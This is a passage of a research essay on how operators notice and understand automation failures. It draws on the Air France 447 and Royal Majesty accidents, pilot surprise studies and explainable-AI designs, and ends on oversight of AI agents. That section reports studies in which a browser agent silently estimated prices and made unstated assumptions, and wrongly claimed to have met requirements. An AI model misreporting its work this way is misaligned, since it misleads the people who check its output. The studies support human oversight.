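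The steering bars, called the flight director, were also a small automation surprise. They disappeared when the airspeeds failed and came back several times without any action by the crew. When they returned, they were in a mode that guided the pilot toward a rate of climb, at one point 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400, instead of toward the cruising altitude. A small label showed the mode, but neither pilot called it out. The BEA suspected that the bars had made the flying pilot more confident in his nose-up inputs, since their return implied that they were working.

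A wrong frame can therefore explain why the returning information helped the pilots so little. It also fits their apparent disregard of the stall warning, which they may have heard and dismissed. In normal law, the computers would not have let the aircraft stall, so a pilot who had not realized that the control law had changed had reason to consider the warning absurd.

However, the only evidence for an overspeed frame is a few remarks and control inputs, and some of the flying pilot's actions contradict it. He selected full thrust when the warning sounded, as a pilot would in a stall at low altitude. The monitoring pilot told the captain that they had tried everything and that he did not understand what was happening. He seems to have had no frame at all, unlike the officers of the Royal Majesty, who had held the same wrong frame for more than a day. No frame explains the first sharp nose-up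 input well either, which came within seconds of the disconnection. The BEA attributed that input to startle and to the co-pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, but could not establish why the inputs persisted.

Endsley could classify a belief in overspeed as failed comprehension, so the two readings overlap. They differ over whether the correct airspeeds should have been enough. On flight 447 they were not, which favours the idea that the pilots needed a new frame. But the test is imperfect because the pilots had good reason to distrust a display that had just failed, they were under extreme stress, and the most useful number, the angle of attack, was never displayed.

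The BEA also studied 17 similar events, which complicate both readings. Those crews had trouble analysing the situation and rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Almost all who heard the stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. In some respects they understood the situation no better than the crew of flight 447, but their aircraft stayed within safe limits while they were confused, and none crashed. Some had set a safe pitch and thrust before doing anything else.

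### Pilots' accounts of being surprised

Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, looked for the same process in incidents that pilots had survived. They interviewed 20 airline pilots, 14 of them instructors or examiners, with an average of 10,892 flying hours, and collected 48 cases of surprise. The difficulty pilots reported most often was having too much or conflicting data.

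In one case a warning indicated that an aircraft's airspeed sensors disagreed, but every display showed the same speed. A windshear system then indicated a failure. The autothrottle increased power during the descent, and the aircraft began to climb. The captain spent three or four minutes trying to work out what was wrong. He never found out, but he stopped trying, switched off the autopilot and autothrottle, and flew by hand, a task he understood, until the landing system's guidance came back. Rankin and colleagues call giving up on an explanation in this way "abandoning the search for a frame", and they added it to the moves in the data-frame theory.

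Another crew settled on an explanation too soon. A first officer, briefly alone in the cockpit, saw a fuel imbalance of 600 kilograms and decided that a tank was leaking, and the captain accepted this when he returned. The checklist included items to rule out other causes, but the two pilots looked for evidence of a leak and eventually shut down a healthy engine. One tank still held as much fuel as before take-off, and the real fault was a damaged valve between the tanks. This is the clearest of the cases in which a crew had the information in front of them but explained it wrongly.

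The researchers' other new move is rapid frame-switching, in which the pilot knows what the new situation is but has only seconds to adapt to it. In one case, a captain on approach meant to disconnect the autothrottle but pressed the adjacent go-around button, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing. The engines went to full power and the nose rose to 30 degrees. The aircraft gained 600 to 700 feet before he disconnected the automation. The first officer saw the mistake at once, but said he still had to switch his mental picture from an approach to an automatic climb, and then to a manual one.

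Pilots disagreed about when to take over. Some wanted to fly by hand as soon as the automation confused them. Others advised waiting, because a hasty input can turn a small upset into a serious one. The initial nose-up input on Flight 447 supports the second group's advice, but doing nothing for long would also have been unsafe because the aircraft was already rolling.

The interviews are good evidence that pilots experience surprise as Rankin and colleagues describe it. They are weaker as a test of the theory, because the pilots gave their accounts afterwards and the researchers sorted them using the theory's categories. The researchers did not try to draw quantitative conclusions from the cases, and they called for further validation.

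De Boer and Dekker tried to test Rankin's reframing model with the Dutch survey data, comparing it with a model in which surprises come from complacency, meaning too much trust in the automation. They reasoned that if complacency were the problem, a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust, and an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal it. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent said their trust had not changed, and only 9 percent reported a large drop. Among those who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89 percent had noticed it themselves. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the reframing model fitted better.

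The results are less decisive than that. A survey about surprises can include only the ones that pilots noticed. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, would have had nothing to report until their ship ran aground. The researchers also compare percentages that have different bases. Pilots named system malfunction in 63 percent of the 180 events, but the figures for excessive trust (12 percent) and poor situation awareness (8 percent) are shares of all 315 reasons that pilots gave. As shares of events, they rise to 21 and 14 percent. The researchers also counted "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots did not understand the system, because aircraft systems rarely fail. This may often be true, but it is the researchers' inference rather than something the pilots reported.

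The survey also compares reframing only with complacency, so it does not separate reframing from missing information. If a display failed to show a mode change, the pilot would notice the problem himself, keep his trust in the automation and perhaps blame a malfunction, as the reframing model also predicts.

### Startle, surprise and training

In *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) proposed a model that distinguishes startle from surprise. Startle is a fast, defensive reaction to a threat, such as a loud bang. Surprise follows when the mismatch between what a person observes and their active frame is large enough to notice. The person must then adjust or replace the frame, which takes slow, deliberate thought. Stress particularly impairs this kind of thought because it ties up working memory and draws attention to whatever seems most threatening.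 A startled pilot may recover quickly if the frame still fits, and a pilot can be surprised and confused without being startled.

*Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019) reports a series of tests of the model. In the first, 20 pilots practised recovering from an upset in a simulator and then faced the same kind of upset again, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the upset was unexpected. They had just refreshed the skill, so lack of knowledge cannot easily explain the difference. In both conditions, every pilot levelled the wings before giving priority to lowering the angle of attack, although the procedure required the opposite order. This suggests that the flying pilot on flight 447, who was also absorbed by the roll at first, reacted in a common way.

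Two further experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, misled participants about which way the aircraft was banking. Although the artificial horizon in front of them showed the true angle, some misread it and steered the wrong way when asked to level the wings. They reacted too quickly for stress to have overwhelmed them, and some took a long time to correct themselves. This is the most direct evidence that an expectation can make people misinterpret correct information while looking at it. It shows that putting the right information on a display may not be enough, though it doesn't refute Endsley, whose model also lets expectations guide perception.

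If pilots struggle to change frames, practice should help, but airline training seldom provides it. The crew of flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year, but without the stream of fault messages that the real event produced. Their stall exercises had been at low altitude, and they had expected the warning. Rankin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Casner and others in which pilots handled abnormal events well in the familiar training scenario but failed to recognise similar events in a different context.

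Landman compared two ways of training pilots to handle unexpected events. Ten pilots practised in varied conditions and mixed order, with little warning. Another ten practised the same responses in fixed conditions, and the instructor told them each time what would happen and what to do. When both groups later faced a new situation, the pilots with unpredictable training were more likely to apply what they had practised, and they made more successful landings. The groups were small, but the result is encouraging because both had learned the same skills.

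General-purpose methods for managing surprise worked less well. Twelve pilots learned a four-step checklist: relax, call out the basic flight readings, outline the problem, and make a plan. They planned and decided better later in the scenario than twelve pilots who had not learned it, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they started the checklist too early. On flight 447, the aircraft left its safe range in less than a minute, so a pause to relax would have been useful only after somebody had stabilised the pitch. An airline taught a simpler method, in which surprised pilots slowly turned their heads from the side window across the instruments to the other pilot. Very few pilots used it in the simulator session that followed.

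Later work has extended these results but not yet replicated the experiment on unpredictable training. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, found that training in sensemaking led pilots to prepare more for contingencies. Better performance was associated with several behaviours that the researchers had predicted, such as buying time before starting to solve the problem, but these associations were no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Training can therefore change how pilots respond to ambiguity, but the evidence that this makes them fly better still comes mostly from Landman's small groups.

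### A function the pilots had not heard of

Practice at reframing also helps only if the pilot knows enough to build the right frame. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 in the first of two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, did not know about MCAS, new software that could push the nose down when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. When a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, the pilots could see and feel the nose going down, but they could not identify the software as the cause. No ordinary display or reasoning exercise would have given them that explanation in the minutes they had. Lack of knowledge explains less about the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, because Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS.

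The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They knew nothing about MCAS either. They followed an older procedure for a runaway stabiliser, cutting the electrical power to the motor that was moving the tail surface, and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the surface by hand.

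## What each view asks designers to build

Designers have to decide in advance what operators will be able to see and what they can do when something looks wrong. They cannot count on an old procedure happening to fit a new fault, as one did for that Lion Air crew. Research on situation awareness offers the most complete procedure for making these decisions. Sensemaking researchers offer techniques, mostly for AI that advises people, and transparency research leaves designers with choices about what to show and when.

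### From an operator's goals to a display

The procedure begins with goal-directed task analysis, a way of finding out what an operator needs to know. As Endsley explains in *Determining SA Requirements*, the analyst works out the goals an operator must achieve, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. Analysts don't start from the steps operators follow, because those steps partly reflect the current equipment and its faults.

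Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, did this for a difficult manoeuvre on the Saint Lawrence River in Canada. One wharf at Trois-Rivières lies at right angles to the river, so ships have to turn 90 degrees to dock. The researchers first outlined the task with an expert who had more than 20 years' experience, then interviewed eight licensed pilots by video for one to two hours each. The pilots watched a recording of a docking, described it, answered questions about what they needed to know, and corrected a draft of the analysis.

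The finished analysis had 8 main goals, 50 smaller goals and decisions, and 116 pieces of information. To make the turn, for example, a pilot needs to know the force and direction of the wind and current (level 1), how much they are affecting the ship's drift (level 2), and where the ship will be and how fast it will be moving at the turn (level 3). Of the 116 items, 80 were at level 1, 26 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. The ship can take half an hour to stop, and a designer who displayed just the 80 level 1 items would leave all the forecasting to the pilot.

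The pilots had two methods of docking, but their goals and information needs were much the same. This supports Endsley's choice to start from goals, since a display built around one method would have suited only some of the pilots. However, the pilots were all very experienced and were answering from memory, and people tend to leave out what they do without thinking. They may also leave out needs that come from automation. A pilot who has never seen a positioning system fail without warning has little reason to mention that he needs to know where its positions come from, so interviewers have to ask about failures as well as normal work.

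Situation-awareness-oriented design begins with goal-directed task analysis. Designers then arrange the information it identifies on a display. SA Technologies' *Design*, a description of the process by Endsley's firm, mentions more than 50 principles for this stage. Designers generally aim to combine data so that people understand the situation at a glance, for example by showing an officer the distance to the nearest shoal instead of leaving the officer to measure it. Finally, they test the display with SAGAT.

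The test's questions usually come from the same analysis as the display. Haffaci and colleagues, for instance, planned to turn their list into a SAGAT questionnaire. If the interviews missed something, the display will leave it out and the test won't reveal the gap. Designers can reduce this risk by also simulating faults that nobody mentioned and recording whether operators notice them. Van de Merwe interviewed navigators before designing the display that improved their awareness, which is some evidence that starting from users' needs works, but his experiment did not compare this approach with another.

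In *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, Endsley (2023) uses automated driving in a Tesla as a worked example. A driver's awareness would cover the task (the traffic ahead), the automation (whether the car is steering itself and has detected the same traffic) and the teamwork (who has to act if a lane closes). *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, SKYbrary's summary of a talk by Endsley, reports her conclusion that displays support awareness best when they show the present and the near future. For example, a driver needs to see that the car is about to change lanes more than to read why it did so a minute ago. The Tesla example shows how to use the design process, but to test whether the process produces safer displays, researchers would have to compare drivers who use a redesigned display with drivers who use the original.

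### Helping people doubt an explanation

An operator can have all the information on the list and still fit it into the wrong frame. Sensemaking researchers therefore want designers to give operators reasons to doubt their explanation and ways to test it.

Designers can show people how the system fails. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), a set of principles for explainable AI (XAI), starts from the claim that people always explain a system to themselves, whatever explanation the designer provides. Seeing failures helps them do this. Mistakes no person would make, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle, are especially helpful because they show users that their mental model is wrong. Cases where a small change would alter the system's answer show people where to be careful.

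Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads people as much as how it works. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. But all 18 were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees, and none was using such a system as their main job at the time, so operators on watch might answer differently.

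*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) presents the Explanation Scorecard, which ranks a system by how much it supports this kind of sensemaking. Here are the scorecard's seven levels, with invented examples for an autopilot like the Royal Majesty's.

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at | The position came from the GPS receiver |
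| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Past voyages on which the position was correct |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | A voyage on which the position was miles off |
| 4. Reasoning | How it decides | The alarm sounds if two position estimates differ by more than 200 metres |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | Both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched |
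| 6. Exploration | What would change the result | An officer cuts the satellite signal in a simulation and finds that the alarm stays silent |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system, which then improves its explanations | An officer reports a false position, and the system changes both its check and its account of the check |

Three researchers used the scorecard to rate 34 systems they found in 165 reports. Two of the systems reached level 7. None scored 5, partly because a system gets the score of its highest feature. For example, one program for self-driving cars explained its failures, which is a level 5 feature, but it scored 6 because it also let users explore. The first two raters initially agreed on only about half of the ratings, so settling them took some negotiation.

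More worryingly, only 11 of the 165 reports described experiments with people. The scorecard has a similar gap. Its levels come from cognitive theory, and using them to rate systems does not show that people who get level 6 explanations understand a system better than people who get level 4 explanations. Its developers suggest that researchers could use the levels in experiments.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He objects to software that recommends an answer and then gives reasons for it, because people fixate on the recommendation or ignore it. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the user proposes a hypothesis and the software gives the evidence for and against it. The software may narrow down the options but doesn't have to pick one. His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions, which reduces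 seven possible conditions to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind.

Miller built his proposal on the data-frame theory, in which people test one frame at a time. He also cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller thinks evaluative AI suits infrequent, important decisions by people who have time to explore. He admits it will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people may ignore the evidence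 just as they ignore explanations now.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI's own answer was wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the answer and the evidence behind it, another saw that evidence but not the answer, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices but no answer. The researchers calculated the weight of each piece of evidence *x* for a hypothesis *h* as

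woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

where *P*(*x* | *h*) is the probability of observing *x* if *h* is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights can simply be added up.

| Average result | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for hidden answer | Evidence about every price |
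|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Departed from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched the facts. The group that saw evidence about every price scored best and took no longer than the others. So the extra effort Miller expected did not appear as extra time, although the researchers did not measure effort itself.

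The advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, people who see its answer make errors at a rate of about 0.74(1 − *p*) + 0.18*p*, and people who see evidence about every price at about 0.53(1 − *p*) + 0.24*p*. The two rates are equal when *p* is roughly 0.76. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, showing the answer would have led to fewer errors if people behaved as they did in the experiment. They might not, since people often change how much they rely on a system as they learn how reliable it is. But many operators work with systems that are right far more than three-quarters of the time, and for them the case for evaluative AI depends on the rare errors being especially serious.

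A smaller experiment, in which 95 other people explained their choices, showed that evidence from a faulty model can mislead people as badly as a recommendation from the same model. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and strong evidence counted against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high.

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from Weick's seven properties of sensemaking. One is that people settle for a plausible account, so they may use an explanation to confirm an answer when it should make them suspicious. In the paper's example, a radiologist's software highlights the edges of a chest X-ray as evidence of COVID-19. This is a sign that the software is relying on irrelevant marks, but the radiologist might decide that the patient had coughed and moved. Another property is that sensemaking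 is retrospective, so the paper also suggests asking people for their own view before showing them the machine's.

Kaur and colleagues take their remedies from organisations that have avoided catastrophes in dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. *Seamful design* leaves some of a system's complexity visible, for instance by showing a doctor patients with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis. *Inducing skepticism* means prompting people to ask whether a result makes sense, or listing the factors that mattered least to it. *Adversarial design* has several people judge the same output separately before discussing it, so that someone is more likely to object. *Continuous monitoring and feedback* lets staff at any level report failures. Kaur and colleagues illustrate these ideas with invented scenarios but don't test them. If doctors had to answer a sceptical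 question after every routine result, they might soon stop reading the questions.

### Choosing what to show, and when

To make a system transparent, a designer can begin by listing every state in which the machine follows different rules or uses different data. The designer must then decide whether to show each state all the time, announce it when it changes, or provide it on request.

*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* argues that people mostly need explanations when something triggers a question, such as "What did it just do?" or "Why didn't it do something else?" Once someone has learned an explanation, the system may not need to repeat it until something important changes. This is sensible advice for explaining why a system acted, but not for presenting the facts that would prompt an operator to ask. An officer who believes he has a satellite position won't ask whether he has one.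 The system should therefore always display the source of the data, its validity and the current mode, and alert the operator when any of them changes.

The machines also have to send this information to each other. The NTSB called the unannounced switch to estimated positions on the Royal Majesty's console a "silent" failure. In a separate letter, it wrote that the receiver's makers should have programmed it to identify itself as an integrated instrument and to send a message stating its mode. Silent failures are now a concern in cars too. Wang (2026) studied how more transparent interfaces might help drivers of semi-automated vehicles when one occurs.

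### Three designs for the Royal Majesty

A team using goal-directed task analysis would start with the watch officer's goal of keeping the ship in safe water. One decision is whether to hold the present course. At level 1 the officer needs the position, its source, the depth and the wind. At level 2 he needs to know how wrong the position might be, and at level 3 how soon the ship could reach shallow water if it is that wrong. The team might draw a circle around the ship on the radar map that grows while the receiver has no satellite signal. At Degani's estimate of half a nautical mile an hour, its radius would have been about 15 miles by 20:00 on the second day, which was close to the real error. But that rate comes from the accident itself, and designers would have had to choose one from typical winds and currents. If they had made the circle too small, it would have falsely reassured the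 officer.

A sensemaking team would want the officer to consider where else the ship could be. Software based on Miller's idea could weigh "we are on the track" against "we have drifted about 15 miles west". The probabilities below are invented. The weights are base-10 logarithms, so a weight of +1 means that a sign is ten times as likely if the ship is on its track as if it has drifted.

| Sign | Probability if on track | Probability if drifted | Weight for "on track" |
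|---|---|---|---|
| GPS shows the ship on track, using satellites | 0.99 | 0.001 | +3.00 |
| GPS shows the ship on track, using dead reckoning | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| An echo where the BA buoy should be | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| No echo from the BB buoy | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.95 |
| High red lights | 0.01 | 0.50 | −1.70 |

Only one of the two GPS rows can apply at a time. If the receiver has its satellites, the weights add up to +0.35, so an officer who began with no preference should still think the ship is about twice as likely to be on its track as off it, even after the missing buoy and the red lights. If the receiver is on dead reckoning, the total is −2.65, or odds of about 450 to 1 against the ship being on its track. The second officer's confidence looks less strange given what he believed about the receiver, because he could have taken every later sign seriously and still kept the same course.

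Software for comparing explanations still depends on good information about its own data. If it had ignored the receiver's "invalid" marker, as the autopilot did, it would have counted the false position as strong evidence, given the same numbers. The officers would then probably have followed it, as Le's participants did with the house.

A transparency team would probably produce the simplest design. The console would always show the source of the position, sound an alarm when the satellite signal was lost, and count the hours since the last satellite fix. An officer could call up an explanation of how the autopilot's alarm works. This design could have helped earliest, because the signal failed about an hour after departure, before the crew had spent a day collecting apparent proof that they were on track. Its weakness is that the crew might have learned to silence the alarm without thinking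 if it sounded at every brief interruption, since they had seen the signal come and go before. The designers would need to distinguish gaps of a few seconds from longer ones.

### Where the advice conflicts

The most basic conflict is over whether to show operators an integrated picture or raw data. Endsley's process favours combining data, because operators have little time and attention to do it themselves. The Nautical Institute's *Designing the digital crew member* likewise expects the bridge of the future to have one display that draws on more sensors. Seamful design favours keeping the raw data visible, because an integrated picture can hide a disagreement between sources that would make someone suspicious. The Royal Majesty's radar screen hid such a disagreement by laying a false map over a true radar image. Designers can do some of both by combining the data, labelling the source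 of each part, and flagging sources that disagree. The support for this compromise comes from argument and from accidents like the Royal Majesty's. Alotaibi and Baber's card-sorting experiment offers only indirect support for leaving people to organise evidence themselves, because it measured consistency.

Designers also have to choose between constant display and display on request. Permanent information takes up space and attention, and Vogl's aviators looked back less often at two demanding tasks when the screen had an extra panel. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* calls it unclear whether a permanent explanation harms performance. Display on request requires people to know when to ask. The Loran-C set was in effect a display on request, and nobody made proper use of it. These arguments imply that designers should keep modes and data sources in view and show reasons only when someone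 asks, but the experiments on transparency mostly compared more information with less, so they provide little evidence about when to show it.

Money spent on better screens can't be spent on better training. A screen works for every crew that joins the ship, including people who have forgotten their course, while each person has to be trained. But a mode label is useless to someone who doesn't know what the mode does, and no label would have corrected the crew's belief that a stable map was accurate. In separate studies, Van de Merwe's navigators did better with a more transparent display, and Landman's pilots did better after unpredictable training. The people, tasks and measures were different, so these results don't show which a shipping company should buy first. The screen seems the better choice for faults the equipment can detect, because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem.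 Training matters more for faults the equipment can't detect.

The last conflict is between keeping operators active and relieving them of work. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that automation creates new ways to make errors and delays the chance to discover them. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* quotes a recommendation to switch automation off sometimes, because people are the backup systems and "they aren't being exercised". Experiments on this choice have produced conflicting results. The meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues supports leaving operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions, but Jamieson and Skraaning's reactor crews handled a stuck valve no worse when automation did more. Evaluative AI is another attempt to keep people active, and in Le's experiment it helped when the AI was wrong half the time.

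Activity also helps little if it produces no new information, as with the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty. If the company had required the officers to take every second position from the Loran-C set, they would have done the same amount of work, and the two sets of positions would have diverged on the chart by the first evening.

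## Whether these views fit AI systems that learn and work unattended

The three redesigns of the Royal Majesty's bridge depend on the equipment working the same way on every voyage. A designer could list the GPS receiver's two ways of finding a position. A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and edits software by itself, has no such list of modes. Its developer may replace the model next month, and the person who gave it a task may not be watching while it works.

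The tasks are also getting longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about an hour. METR has since reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Someone who delegates one of the longer tasks may therefore come back to most of a day's work that is more likely to have failed than succeeded.

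Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training, but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. A researcher who had learned how far to rely on the agents from their work in March, or from one kind of task, would have been badly wrong about other work.

### A mental model of a system that keeps changing

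Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) updates Bainbridge's paper for systems that learn from data. Endsley gives two reasons why people struggle to form a mental model of such a system. The first is that nobody wrote its rules, so no manual can list them, and even the developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on. People have to learn its strengths and weaknesses from experience, and a 2021 study that she cites found that their conclusions are often wrong and hard to correct. The second reason is that the system may later change without people noticing.

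People are also poor judges of their own awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 percent thought the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported more complacency. Both groups may be right, because a driver who isn't steering can look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others. But drivers who can't tell when their awareness has dropped won't know when to pay more attention.

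Endsley and the National Academies conclude that learning systems need to display more information in real time. A display can show changes the operator has missed and how well the system is handling the current situation. Endsley proposes showing what the system has perceived, how it interprets this, what it predicts, what its goals are, and whether it can handle what is coming.

The diagnosis holds up better than the proposed remedy, transparency. Endsley cites two reviews that found benefits from transparency, but in experiments such as Mercado's and Wright's the agent behaved the same way throughout, so the results can't show that a display makes up for an outdated mental model. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that the "same" agent can change through a new model version, rewritten instructions, extra tools or stored memories of earlier sessions.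 Software could record and announce each change, much as the receiver should have announced its switch to dead reckoning. That would tell an operator that the agent has changed, but not which tasks it now does worse. To learn that, the operator would have to rerun some old tasks with known answers.

A real-time display also needs somebody to look at it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One would give an agent a prompt, do something else and come back to inspect the result, and another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. These people need a record they can check afterwards. That is often enough for code, which can wait for a review, but an agent has to stop and ask before it makes a payment or deletes a file.

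When an agent asks a person to approve an action, the person may not review it closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that those who reported giving agents more autonomy also more often approved their actions without close review. The survey can't show which led to the other. Most developers said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

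### Information needs that appear during the work

Goal-directed task analysis produced 116 items for docking a ship at Trois-Rivières because the wharf, the river and the pilot's goal stay much the same. Lou and colleagues argue that such a list is hard to write for an AI agent because the agent is open-ended. It chooses and revises its steps as it works, and it produces text and code whose soundness is hard to judge from appearance. The instructions and abilities behind its behaviour may also differ between sessions.

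In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two people noticed.

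An analyst listing information needs would probably not have thought of state residency before the agent reached the ticket page. The goals also changed. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted to handle it in a different way. Others changed their requests after seeing some results.

A designer could list categories instead of items. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this with a "specification" that set out the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed. They compared it with a flowchart of the agent's steps and with a short text that linked to evidence. Twelve people caught 65 percent of wrong answers with the specification, 52 percent with the linked text and 39 percent with the flowchart. They tested each design on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People took longest with the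 specification, averaging nearly nine minutes.

The team then built the specification into a full interface and tested it on 12 new people. Each checked four finished answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73 percent with the original display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Judging by the averages in the report, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the original.

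The extra confidence is understandable, because the screen showed a green tick where the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The researchers wrote the display's annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own record. In the earlier comparison, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In Klein's terms, a sensible plan gave them a frame, and they fitted the details to it. People could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit.

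### Where people miss a coding agent's errors

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with the most detailed experiment so far on how this kind of checking fails. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

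They obtained usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
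| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never had evidence of the defect. A better display probably would not have solved this, because the decisive evidence did not exist until somebody ran the right test or read the code with the right question in mind, and a person had to suspect the refunds to do either. This fits Klein's claim that people need a competing explanation before they can look for evidence against the one they hold. The five people who misread the evidence are a purer case of failed sensemaking, but they are a small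 share of the 35 cases in which somebody produced it.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Those more skilled in Python fixed more defects, from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to teach people how to check the agents' work.

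Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They recognised defects more often, though they were no more likely to run extra checks. Practice may explain some of this improvement. A visible failure also seemed to sharpen people's attention, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the 1 of 11 figure, so the result needs repeating.

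The overall success rate of 39 percent applies only to these defects, since participants fixed one of them 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent. The tasks were also much smaller than those in OpenAI's figures. When the work is longer, a person has more places to look and remembers less of what they asked for, so I expect checking to be harder, but no experiment described here tests this.

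Studies of professional developers don't fill the gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) covers 17 developers, 12 from one company, who delegated fairly small tasks and could therefore skip live monitoring and review the result instead. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also reports that developers have to keep up an understanding of code they didn't write while monitoring, reviewing and fixing an agent's work. These developers are describing the loss of a mental model of their own product. An autopilot didn't threaten operators' understanding in the same way, because it steered the ship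 but didn't modify it.

### Whether a model's account of its reasons is true

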